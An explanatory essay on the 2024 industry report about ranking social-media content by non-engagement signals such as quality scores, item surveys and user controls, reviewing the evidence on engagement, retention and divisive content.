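# The 2024 report on ranking content by signals other than engagement, by Smitha Milli and co-authors

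## What is the report, and how was it made?

Social networks, video sites and shopping apps hold far more items than anyone could look at, so their software ranks the items and shows each user the top of the list. Most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, or how likely a user is to click, like, comment, share or keep watching. In February 2024, ten people from universities, Pinterest, LinkedIn and the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit for people who have worked on safety at online platforms, published *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on what else could go into the ranking. They set out what platform staff and researchers agreed on at a closed one-day workshop and listed the public evidence they could find for each point.

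A non-engagement signal is any information other than engagement that a platform uses to rank items. The main kinds are ratings of an item's quality, answers to survey questions, and the settings and buttons that let users control their own feeds. The authors see "much unrealized potential" in these signals, both for platforms and for society. They would still use engagement, and hold that ranking by predicted engagement brings users back but that adding other signals can bring them back more. They think the two most promising steps for the near term are wider use of surveys about single items ("Was this video worth your time?") and better quality scores.

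### How a feed gets its order

Ranking has two stages. First, machine-learning models estimate how likely a given user is to take each possible action on an item. The authors write these estimates as pClick, pComment and so on. Then a formula, the value function, turns the estimates into one score per item, usually by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. The item with the highest score goes first.

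Take an invented feed with this value function:

score = pClick + 5 × pComment + w × pQuality

Here pQuality is a model's estimate of how good a post is, by a standard that is the same for every user. Post A has a pClick of 0.30, a pComment of 0.02 and a pQuality of 0.2. Post B has 0.20, 0.02 and 0.8. If w, the weight on quality, is 0, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.30, so A ranks higher. If w is 0.2, A gains 0.04 and B gains 0.16, so B ranks higher, with 0.46 to A's 0.44. B ranks higher whenever w is above one sixth. The platform then expects to lose one click for every ten times it shows B instead of A. It would need experiments to find out whether it regains those clicks later.

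Real value functions have the same form but many more terms. Twitter released its formula in 2023, the first major platform to do so according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. Jeff Allen, one of the report's ten authors, spotted the weights in a file that came with the code. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research center at New York University, a like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet. In August 2026 the company, by then called X, published newer weights. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report to moderators.

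The weights multiply predicted probabilities. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received, so some people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large for the prediction to matter. A one-in-10,000 chance that a user will report a post lowers its score by 0.0234, and a chance of just under 5% that the same user will like it raises the score by the same amount.

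Someone has to pick the weights, and Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, note that employees usually do it by hand, going by experiments, user surveys and their own judgment. This can go wrong. Facebook once gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like, and internal evidence tied the heavy weight on "angry" to more misinformation and toxic content. The three researchers worked out what the weights ought to be in a simple model where the aim is to show the user the better of two items. Leaving aside producers who try to game the ranking, the best weight on an action j is proportional to

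VF<sub>j</sub> / σ<sub>j</sub>²

VF<sub>j</sub> ("value-faithfulness") is how much more likely the user is to take the action on the better item than on the worse one, and σ<sub>j</sub>² is the variance of the model's error in predicting the action. If one action separates good items from bad twice as well as another, but has four times the variance, it should get half the weight. Survey answers about whether a video was worth watching should be very faithful to what the user values, but platforms collect so few that models predict them badly, which lowers their weight.

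### Six kinds of metric and four kinds of goal

People who argue about feeds often use the same word for different things, and Cunningham and colleagues define their terms in the opening pages. They sort what platforms measure into six groups.

| Metric | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether users keep choosing to come back | Daily active users, sessions |
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
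| Quality score | A rating of an item as better or worse, whoever is viewing it | Spam score, toxicity score |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one item | "Is this item informative?" |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about their overall experience, attitudes or well-being | "Rate your YouTube experience today" |
| User control | A setting or button that directly changes what the user sees | Follow, mute, "see less like this" |

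Retention and engagement are the two terms people most often confuse. Someone who opens an app every morning and reads for a minute without interacting with anything counts fully toward retention but hardly at all toward engagement.

Some signals could fit more than one category, so the authors had to decide where to put them. They count a like as engagement rather than a control because other people can see it and it does not directly set what the feed will show. The words "see less" appear both in surveys and on buttons, but the two draw on different samples. A platform puts a survey question to a small random share of users, while a button is available to everyone and the data come only from those who choose to press it. Clicks and likes are also unrepresentative, since a small fraction of users produces most of them. Quality scores include marks for an item's origin, such as a flag on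 copied material. They also include survey answers that a platform has averaged for each item, because the average no longer depends on who is viewing it.

The authors also distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue a metric, and "the platform maximizes engagement" means something different at each level.

| Level | What it governs | What "maximizing engagement" would mean |
|---|---|---|
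| Topline objective | Goals for a team or the whole company | Leadership judges the year by total likes, comments or hours watched |
| Holdout objective | A team's goals over 6 to 12 months | Users who get the team's new features should click more than a random group kept off them |
| Launch objective | Whether to release a feature after a test of a week or two | The feature goes out if clicks rise during the test |
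| Value function objective | The score of each item | Predicted clicks and comments carry the weight in the formula |

A company can rely on engagement at one level and not at another. Its leadership may care about daily active users and revenue and never look at likes, while its value function consists almost entirely of predicted engagement, because a click on the next post is much easier to predict than a visit months later. Similarly, a feature that reduces clickbait can fail to launch because clicks fall during a two-week test, even if a year-long holdout (the report's term is "holdback") would have shown users coming back more often.

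In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), the journalist Justin Hendrix interviewed two of the report's authors, Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer. Stray said that nobody had ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. Iyer said that engagement terms had always dominated ranking and still did. Both were describing the value function, and both can be right because that formula includes other terms but gives them less weight than engagement.

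### The workshop

Stray says the workshop was needed because companies keep their results from one another as trade secrets, academics cannot run the experiments, and smaller or newer platforms have neither the users for large tests nor 15 years of experience to draw on.

Before the meeting, the authors drafted 20 propositions, using public information and what they knew from their own jobs. Eighteen people then spent eight hours discussing and rewording them and looking for consensus. The participants represented seven large platforms, three universities and one institute, and also included former employees of an eighth platform. They spent one hour on subjects they chose themselves, including generative AI. The whole conversation was off the record.

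Afterwards the authors wrote up the discussion and added public evidence to the propositions, which number 19 in the published text. They drew on academic papers, company blog posts and news stories, and heavily on internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. All ten reviewed the text, and the workshop's organizers made the editorial decisions.

Leaked documents had already shown that Facebook cut the engagement weights for political content. At the workshop, two more platforms said they also used modified ranking for political and health content. Stray told Hendrix that the authors could not name those two platforms, so readers can check only the Facebook case.

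"In some sense, we are just documenting conventional wisdom," Stray said in the same interview, and that seems the right way to read the report. It is good evidence of what experienced people in the industry believe. Their beliefs carry some weight because they have seen experiments that nobody outside will ever see, and because they work for competing companies. Iyer, who had spent about four and a half years at Meta, Facebook's parent company, said that many of the things he had seen there matched what other companies had found.

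Outsiders cannot check the private results, though. The report usually refers to "multiple platforms" or "many participants" and seldom gives a count, let alone a sample size or the number of tests that had the opposite result. Readers also cannot tell whether seven companies each reached a conclusion through their own experiments or whether some picked it up from the others' blog posts and former staff. The authors write that they know of no clear public evidence on whether ranking by item-level surveys helps retention, which is an important question.

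The public evidence also relies heavily on one company, Meta, and is not always independent of the people citing it. The Haugen leak made some of Iyer's work at Meta public. Allen is a former Facebook data scientist, and the report cites his 2019 analyses of low-quality content on the site. In such cases, the expert's private knowledge and the public document may come from the same work inside the company.

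### The authors, and Milli's place among them

The ten authors, with their affiliations at the time, were:

- Tom Cunningham and Jeff Allen, Integrity Institute
- Sana Pandey and Jonathan Stray, University of California, Berkeley
- Leif Sigerson and Behnam Rezaei, Pinterest
- Bonnie Barrilleaux and Mohit Kothari, LinkedIn
- Ravi Iyer, University of Southern California
- Smitha Milli, Cornell Tech

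Four of the ten authors worked for companies whose business depends on ranking. Those companies benefit from a report that shows the industry already working on the problem. But the authors also say outright that engagement often conflicts with quality, which reflects poorly on the industry. The report also could not have been written without people from inside the industry.

The report doesn't credit sections to particular authors, but Milli had spent years researching the subject's underlying problem of how to infer what people value from what they do. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treated whether a user values a tweet as a hidden yes-or-no fact, and estimated its probability from everything the user did with the tweet. They needed one action whose meaning they could take as given, so they chose Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed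 that people who press it do not value the tweet. They then used data from millions of users to estimate how much the other actions should count. A retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger than a click. In the report's terms, they used a user control to interpret engagement. Their estimates depend on the assumption about the button, and they could not test them by watching engagement rise, because they were trying to measure value instead.

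Milli has since joined Meta as a research scientist in the AI & Society group of FAIR, its AI research laboratory. According to the Foresight Institute's *Smitha Milli* page, Milli now works on the collective governance of AI systems and "pluralistic alignment", which means making AI work for people who disagree with one another.

### Pinterest's Field Guide

In March 2024 Pinterest presented the work to the industry as a "Field Guide to Non-Engagement Signals", produced with UC Berkeley and the Integrity Institute. The passage that Social Media Today quoted from the guide matches the central part of the report's abstract word for word. Sigerson and Wendy Matheny, who worked on public policy at Pinterest, introduced the guide in a blog post. They used a comparison from their chief executive, Bill Ready, that people cannot look away from a car crash, but nearly all will say no if asked whether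 they want to see another. According to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*, Pinterest meant the guide to help platforms make informed decisions, not to tell them what to do.

The guide was presented a little more confidently than the report's findings justify. Search Engine Land lists "how to tune for emotional well-being" among the guide's practical uses, but Milli and co-authors found that changes to ranking seldom shift measures of well-being enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. Pinterest showcased a feature that lets people choose which body types, hair patterns and skin tones they see first. Under the report's definitions, this is a user control, and few users touch those on most platforms. Social Media Today also questioned how widely the advice applies, since Pinterest is largely a place to shop and can probably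 play down raw engagement more easily than X, where people come to react to the news.

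## What does engagement ranking achieve, and what do quality scores add?

Platforms rank by predicted engagement mainly because people then use them more. The usual test moves a random group of users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, and compares them with everyone else. Several companies at the workshop had kept such groups going for months or years. They reported that these users spent much less time on the platform and came back less often. Cunningham and colleagues also collected the public results:

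| Test | Period measured | Change on the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | Time spent fell 3% and was still falling at the end |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent fell 20% on average |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent fell 10% on average |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Long-term holdout | About 38% fewer impressions a day |

An impression is one item shown to one user. Guess and colleagues ran the 2020 tests with Meta during the US election campaign and reported them in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes* (2023). According to Prithvi Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), participants spent some of their time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

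None of these figures measures retention, since people can open an app just as often while scrolling less each time. There is strong public evidence that engagement-heavy ranking increases use, but readers mostly have to trust the companies' statements at the workshop that it brings people back.

Milli and co-authors add three cautions about these tests. First, the comparison group gets the platform's full ranking formula, which includes quality scores and much else, so the tests do not isolate the effect of predicted engagement. Second, the "chronological" feeds usually keep some quality filters and rules for variety, so they are not purely chronological. Third, the tests measure only the effects on people reading the feed. If a platform moved everyone to chronological order, creators would probably post at different times and in different styles, and an experiment on a small group cannot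 capture that.

It is even harder to learn which kinds of engagement bring people back. A ranking formula often has hundreds of terms, and a platform would need many large, long experiments to measure how each weight affects retention, so it can test only a few of the possible combinations. It can instead search existing data for actions that tend to precede later visits, which gives more precise but biased estimates. For example, people who write long comments may return more often because they already liked the platform, in which case getting other people to comment would do little to increase retention.

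The participants knew of no agreed method, but they shared a rule of thumb that actions involving more time, effort or intent are worth more. A repost with added text counts for more than a bare repost, and bookmarking a post or following its author is a good sign. The public example is YouTube, which in 2012 switched from maximizing clicks alone to maximizing a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but YouTube reported higher retention in the long run.

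### Quality scores and the long run

Two public experiments followed users long enough to see whether weight on quality pays off later, and in both the early result was misleading.

Facebook gave a random group of users, which it called the "minimal integrity holdout", a ranking formula with fewer quality terms. The terms against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising, made the most difference. After a month, users in the holdout were more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active.

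YouTube lowered the ranking scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5%. By three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group.

A launch test of one or two weeks would probably have given the wrong answer in both experiments. A plausible explanation, which neither experiment tested, is that clicks drop immediately when people stop seeing certain headlines, but people take time to notice that the feed has become more worthwhile. Even a team that judges its work over 6 to 12 months might miss the benefit, because the Facebook results show only that the reversal came somewhere between one month and two years. Ravi Iyer, one of the report's authors, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade anyone to accept worse numbers now for a gain in two years, when nobody knows what will be good by then.

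Researchers outside the companies have also found a short-term drop in engagement. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group of users for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer ads. Six weeks may be too short to reveal a later gain like the one YouTube saw by three months.

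The report claims that weight on quality "often significantly increases long-term retention", but two public cases are not much support for "often". The two-year Facebook result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and the YouTube result comes from a quotation by Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the company's recommendations. The report gives no sample size or margin of error for either. Both companies measured activity or watch time, not visits. Facebook also removed several terms together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered in the long run. Scores that catch clickbait might help retention while other scores, such as those for informativeness, do nothing.

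The authors also list platforms that rank by quality. Google pays people to rate search results, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". But these examples provide little evidence about retention because, as the authors point out, platforms have other reasons to care about quality, including advertisers, regulators, app stores and ethics.

### Do engagement and quality conflict?

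Many participants had found that engagement conflicted with quality on their own platforms, and some described the conflict as large. They saw it most in political and health content and in posts that spread through long chains of resharing. If the posts that people engaged with most were also the best ones, a platform would have little need for quality scores.

Some of the best public evidence comes from inside Facebook. According to Jeff Allen, a 2019 internal analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be low quality by the company's own scoring. In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world and compared their answers with the posts' reach. The posts that reached the most people, especially the top 1–2%, were rated "good" less often than average and "bad" more often. Outside the company, Rathje, Van Bavel and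 van der Linden found in 2021 that people shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own.

Mosleh, Jennifer Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, tested the idea on many more platforms. They collected nearly 11 million posts with links to news sites, mostly from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. Each site had a quality rating from 0 to 1 that combined the judgments of fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They compared posts by the same person, so the result could not be due to popular users happening to share bad sources.

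On all seven platforms, a user's links to lower-quality sites got more likes and reshares than the same user's links to higher-quality sites. The gap was small, with links to the worst sites getting about 7% more on average than links to the best. Good sources still received far more engagement in total because people posted them much more often. The gap seems to come more from low engagement with well-known outlets such as *The New York Times* than from unusually high engagement with the worst sites.

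The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so ranking algorithms cannot be the whole cause. Mosleh and colleagues think users may prefer novel, negative or moralizing material. On X, the only platform with data on views, quality was only a fifth as strongly related to views as to engagement, so the extra engagement did not bring a proportionally larger audience. The researchers could not include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and they rated whole sites instead of individual articles.

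A feed can also conflict with a user's values, even when nobody calls the posts bad. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 American X users about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism. In September and October 2024, a browser extension collected the posts each person saw in the algorithmic "For You" feed and in the feed of accounts they followed. Posts from followed accounts matched people's stated values, but the algorithm tended to amplify the posts that matched those values less.

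Replies seem to be the main reason. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts that went against their values. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Epstein as seeing some evidence that X's algorithm learned more from replies than from more common actions. The effect was stronger for Democrats, but the researchers could not establish why. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) says more broadly that people tend to engage more with content they disagree with. That goes too far if it includes likes and reposts, since Epstein found the meaningful mismatch in replies.

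The results describe X in 2024, and the company has since changed its formula. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, told users in August 2026 that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait". X had just given that prediction 15 times more weight for friends' posts, and Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If so, a platform can greatly reduce ragebait by changing how it uses engagement, without adding a quality score. The study also did not measure quality, because a post that offends one user's values may suit another's. Milli and co-authors had found a related mismatch on Twitter, where users were less keen to see the political tweets in their ranked feeds.

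### Why some chronological feeds looked worse

Two of the experiments with chronological feeds seem to contradict this. In 2020, the share of impressions from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram when users moved to chronological order. On Twitter, the share of "marginally abusive" impressions was about 8% higher in the chronological group.

Even these results are mixed. On Facebook, the chronological feed was worse by one standard of quality, but it cut uncivil content by almost half. On Twitter, Bandy and Lazovich (2023) point out in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* that people with the ranked feed still saw more marginally abusive tweets in total, because they saw more tweets of every kind. The chronological feed had 38% fewer impressions and an 8% higher rate of marginally abusive tweets, so a user on it would see about a third fewer of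 them.

Cunningham and colleagues explain the contrary results by noting that the ranked feeds already used quality scores, which may have kept out the untrustworthy sources. The experiments compared a feed ranked by engagement and quality with one that had less of both.

The same fact makes it hard to measure the conflict from what users see. Suppose a platform has four equally common kinds of post, and each scores 0 or 1 on engagement and on quality:

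| Post | Engagement | Quality | Total | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

Across all four posts, engagement and quality are uncorrelated. But if the feed shows only posts with a total of at least 1, post A disappears, and the correlation among the other three is −0.5. This happens because a post with low engagement gets into the feed only if its quality is high, and a post with low quality gets in only if its engagement is high. A researcher who studied only what users saw would find a conflict between engagement and quality that does not exist in the full set.

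Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one also fails to show that engagement ranking raises quality. The posts in the ranked feed have an average quality of 2/3, compared with 1/2 for all four posts, but this improvement comes entirely from the quality score. Ranking by engagement alone would show C and D, whose average quality is also 1/2.

The workshop participants still thought they had enough evidence of a real conflict. The Mastodon result is useful because no ranking formula chooses what people see on Mastodon. To settle this on a ranked platform, researchers would need to rate a random sample of everything the platform could have shown, including posts that hardly anyone saw.

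### Approval from people who usually disagree

One way to find good posts is to look at who engages with them. Suppose one comment gets 90 likes from the political left and 10 from the right, while another gets 40 from each. A simple count puts the first ahead, by 100 to 80. A score that counts only the likes from whichever side gave fewer puts the second ahead, by 40 to 10. Researchers call this approach bridging-based ranking, though real systems use more complicated formulas. The result works as a quality score because it is the same for every viewer, and a platform can calculate it largely from data it already has.

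In 2020 Facebook found that comments with engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. They drew less engagement involving bullying and contained more helpful and respectful language. Twitter used a similar idea in Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts. The system favors notes supported by raters on both sides of their main divide. In 2022 Twitter's researchers found that these notes were rated more helpful and did more to correct false information.

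The finding about false information is more convincing than the finding that people rate the selected notes well, which we should expect from a system that selects notes for broad approval. Both public cases involve short responses to something else, and the method might work less well for ordinary posts. Stray told Hendrix that an article Republicans love and Democrats hate is probably not as good for society as one that both sides like. That seems generally right, but an accurate article on a divisive subject may get approval from only one side, and a pleasant, empty one may get it from both. The authors write that quality is "often" related to diverse engagement, which is suitably cautious.

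Other quality scores need people to label examples, which is slow and expensive. The participants agreed that generative AI would probably make labeling cheaper and faster, so platforms could check more of their content. Each platform would still have to decide what it means by quality. The participants did not settle how to keep humans involved in decisions about individual posts. The discussion of AI labeling was speculative in early 2024, but Mosleh and colleagues soon used the technique for a related task. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate the political leaning of news sites, and checked its ratings against established measures.

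### Is retention a fair yardstick?

Milli and her co-authors judge both engagement ranking and quality scores largely by whether they bring users back. Stray defended this measure in the interview with Hendrix. He argued that people who return to a product for months or years are "getting something out of it", and that we spend more of our time on things that matter to us.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show mathematically how people can use a platform heavily and gain very little from it. They compare this to eating a bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who sees the empty bowl may refill it, even if the guest was hoping to stop.

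In their model, each user has a reflective side, whose preferences count as what the user really wants, and an impulsive side. The reflective side decides whether to open the app. After each item, there is a chance q that it still wants more. There is also a chance p that an item is tempting enough to carry the user straight to the next one, whether or not the reflective side wants to go on. If v is the average value of a wanted item and W is the value of doing something else with the time, then

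average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wanted. The second part covers the extra items that impulse adds, each of which costs the user W. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results are:

| Pull of impulse (p) | Items per session | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
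| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

When a platform makes its content more tempting in this way, session length doubles while the benefit to the user falls to zero, and then the user suddenly quits. The researchers allow that more tempting content can also be more valuable, in which case session length and user benefit can rise together for a while. The platform cannot tell which is happening from session length alone.

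In the model, retention is a much better signal than engagement, because the user's reflective side decides whether to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms watch how many people use the service and how often, as well as how long they stay. In the example, anyone whose alternative is worth less than 2 will visit when p is 0, but the cutoff falls to about 1.1 when p is 0.8. People with better alternatives leave, while those who remain have longer sessions. A long holdout can detect this if it keeps counting the people who leave, which is a good reason to trust Facebook's two-year result more than its one-month result.

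Even so, a user's return shows only that a visit is worth at least as much as the alternative. At p = 5/6, the user still comes back but gains nothing by doing so. Retention can also rise without any improvement in the feed if the alternatives get worse.

Stray's defense depends most on whether people choose to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a video embedded on another site can draw someone in before they can reflect and refuse, and they leave habit formation to future work. If someone opens an app out of habit 20 times a day, those visits count toward retention as much as visits they would choose on reflection.

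## Does it help to ask users what they want to see?

A platform learns little from a return visit about what someone thought of a particular post, so it can learn more by asking. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already surveyed users about single items, with questions such as "Was this video worth your time?", and used models to predict the answers. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have publicly described their surveys, and Social Media Today reports that Pinterest also surveys its users.

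### From a few answers to a score for every post

Very few people answer survey questions. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a question on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those questions. That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

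Platforms get around this by predicting the missing answers. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok does it:

1. TikTok places a question in some users' feeds. One version asks about a video they recently watched and offers "I like it", "Neither like nor dislike it" and "I don't like it".
2. It trains a model on the answers, using what it knows about each user and each video.
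3. The model estimates how likely any user is to give each answer about any video, including users who never saw a question.
4. TikTok multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds it to the video's ranking score, alongside predicted likes and follows.

Some people answer surveys much more often than others, which would tilt the model toward their preferences. TikTok therefore trains another model to predict each person's probability of answering, and divides the weight of their answer by that probability. An answer from someone with a 2% chance of responding counts five times as much as one from someone with a 10% chance.

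The predictions are rough. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the model accounts for only about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared). If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the video with the higher prediction in a random pair gets the better answer about 56% of the time.

But even weak predictions are useful when a platform chooses from a great many videos. If it showed only the 10% of videos with the highest predicted ratings, then on the same assumption, users' actual ratings of those videos would average about 0.35 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely answers spread) above the overall average. That is roughly the difference between the 50th and 64th percentiles. The gain would be smaller wherever predicted engagement already favors the same videos. Several platforms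 also found that one model could do well on some subjects and badly on others, such as cats and politics, so they might have to collect extra answers on the subjects it predicts badly.

### Choosing the question

Users' answers depend a lot on how a question is worded. Participants had often found that users answer quite differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would anger other people. Survey researchers have long asked about other people because respondents may not want to admit something about themselves.

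Several participants also said it was hard to get users to give anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and in practice the answers do not distinguish a fairly worthwhile video from a very worthwhile one. YouTube has used a five-option scale with one unfavorable option, "not good", and four favorable ones ranging from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

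Users' answers to a suitable question can help a platform find low-quality posts. In 2020 Facebook began using predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey in its ranking of political content. Views of misinformation fell by 12% during a 15-day test.

Platforms sometimes have ulterior motives for the questions they choose, though. Several had experimented with wording until they found questions whose answers matched their existing quality scores. Cunningham and colleagues say that a company can look for an innocuous question that "justifies a more controversial intervention". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. It is easier to defend demoting a post because users think it is bad for the world than because the company thinks it is false.

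This need not be dishonest. If users really give those answers, the company has learned something about what they think. But a company that tries 20 wordings and keeps the one whose answers support its position has much weaker evidence of public support than the final survey suggests. To judge that evidence, outsiders would need to see the other 19 wordings and their results.

### Do surveys bring people back?

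The report's abstract says that platforms can increase retention further by asking users what they want to see, but Milli and co-authors knew of no clear public evidence for this. They relied on the workshop, where multiple platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. Other models did not, and the result depended on the survey's wording and on how the platform defined retention. The correlations might also only reflect how much people already liked the platform.

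Companies have published more since then. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked users directly how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they had just been shown. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they put this question and two older ones to separate samples of users in 18 countries. They then checked how much the answers to each question helped a model predict whether a user would return to watch recommended videos the next day.

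| Survey answer given to the model | Number of answers | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None, only data on activity, content and users | – | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |

The "worth your time" question added nothing. The question about returning helped, but it had an advantage, because someone who opens the app every day can truthfully answer "very likely" even after a dull video. The model already used 28 days of each user's activity, which should remove some of that advantage but perhaps not all.

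The better evidence comes from an experiment in which Bakhshi and colleagues changed the ranking itself. They trained a model to predict whether a user would say they were likely to return. They gave videos with a predicted probability above 0.76 a fixed boost, gave those below 0.38 a penalty that grew as the probability fell, and left the rest unchanged. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026%). That is about three extra sessions for every 10,000, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from less than one to nearly six. Complaints changed much more, with reported content falling by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%.

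The preprint of *Retentive Relevance* (2025) claimed "substantial improvements" in engagement and retention. The published version limits this claim to the short term and says that the results do not establish longer-run effects, although its subtitle still includes the phrase "Long-Term User Value".

In January 2026 Meta described a similar system, based on the question about interests, for its short-video feed, Facebook Reels. Of the videos that Meta's older rules of thumb picked as matching a user's interests, 48.3% actually did. The survey model raised that to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says retention also improved, but gives no figure and does not say how long the test ran.

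The better ratings are not very surprising, because Meta had trained the model to find videos that would do well on that question. The rise in engagement is more interesting, since it suggests that showing people what they say interests them need not reduce their activity. The claim about retention seems to conflict with the table above, where answers about interests barely improved the prediction of next-day return. Both results could be right, because a person's opinion of one video may have little to do with whether they come back tomorrow, while a whole feed of better-matched videos could still make them more likely to return.

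Two other companies have reported tiny gains in retention. Kuaishou ran a seven-day test in two parts of its service, and its retention measure rose by about 0.04% in each. TikTok reported a 0.01% rise in long-term retention after it upgraded its survey model, but didn't say how long "long-term" was. Because TikTok was already using a survey model, its result doesn't show how much it gains from using surveys at all.

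Ranking by predicted survey answers probably brings people back slightly more often, at least in the first week or two, but it is still unknown whether the gain lasts. When Facebook removed quality terms from its ranking, the result after a month was the opposite of the result after two years, so a 14-day test of surveys could understate the long-term effect as easily as overstate it. Companies also ran all four tests on their own systems and chose what to publish. A holdout test that measured how often people visit over a year or more would be far more convincing.

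Asking people whether they will return has a further problem. In the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, impulse keeps users scrolling after they would rather stop, and such a user could honestly say they are "very likely" to return. Users who answer "Was this video worth your time?" are at least judging the video's value. The question that best predicts retention may therefore be a worse guide to what people value.

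### What Twitter users said they wanted

Company tests show little about what a feed would contain if it were ranked by users' answers about what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this on Twitter, without the company's help, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, what its politics were, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like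 it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge the tweets' content, with similar results.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
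| Readers' opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms tune their feeds to bring people back and that good feelings would do that. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

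Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. For political content, at least, what kept people reading differed from what they said they wanted. Economists often trust behavior over statements because people may give answers that make them look good. But the same people answered the same question about both feeds, so a general wish to look good would not easily explain why the ranked political tweets did worse.

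The researchers then built a third feed from the answers. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets a person had rated as 1 if the person wanted tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

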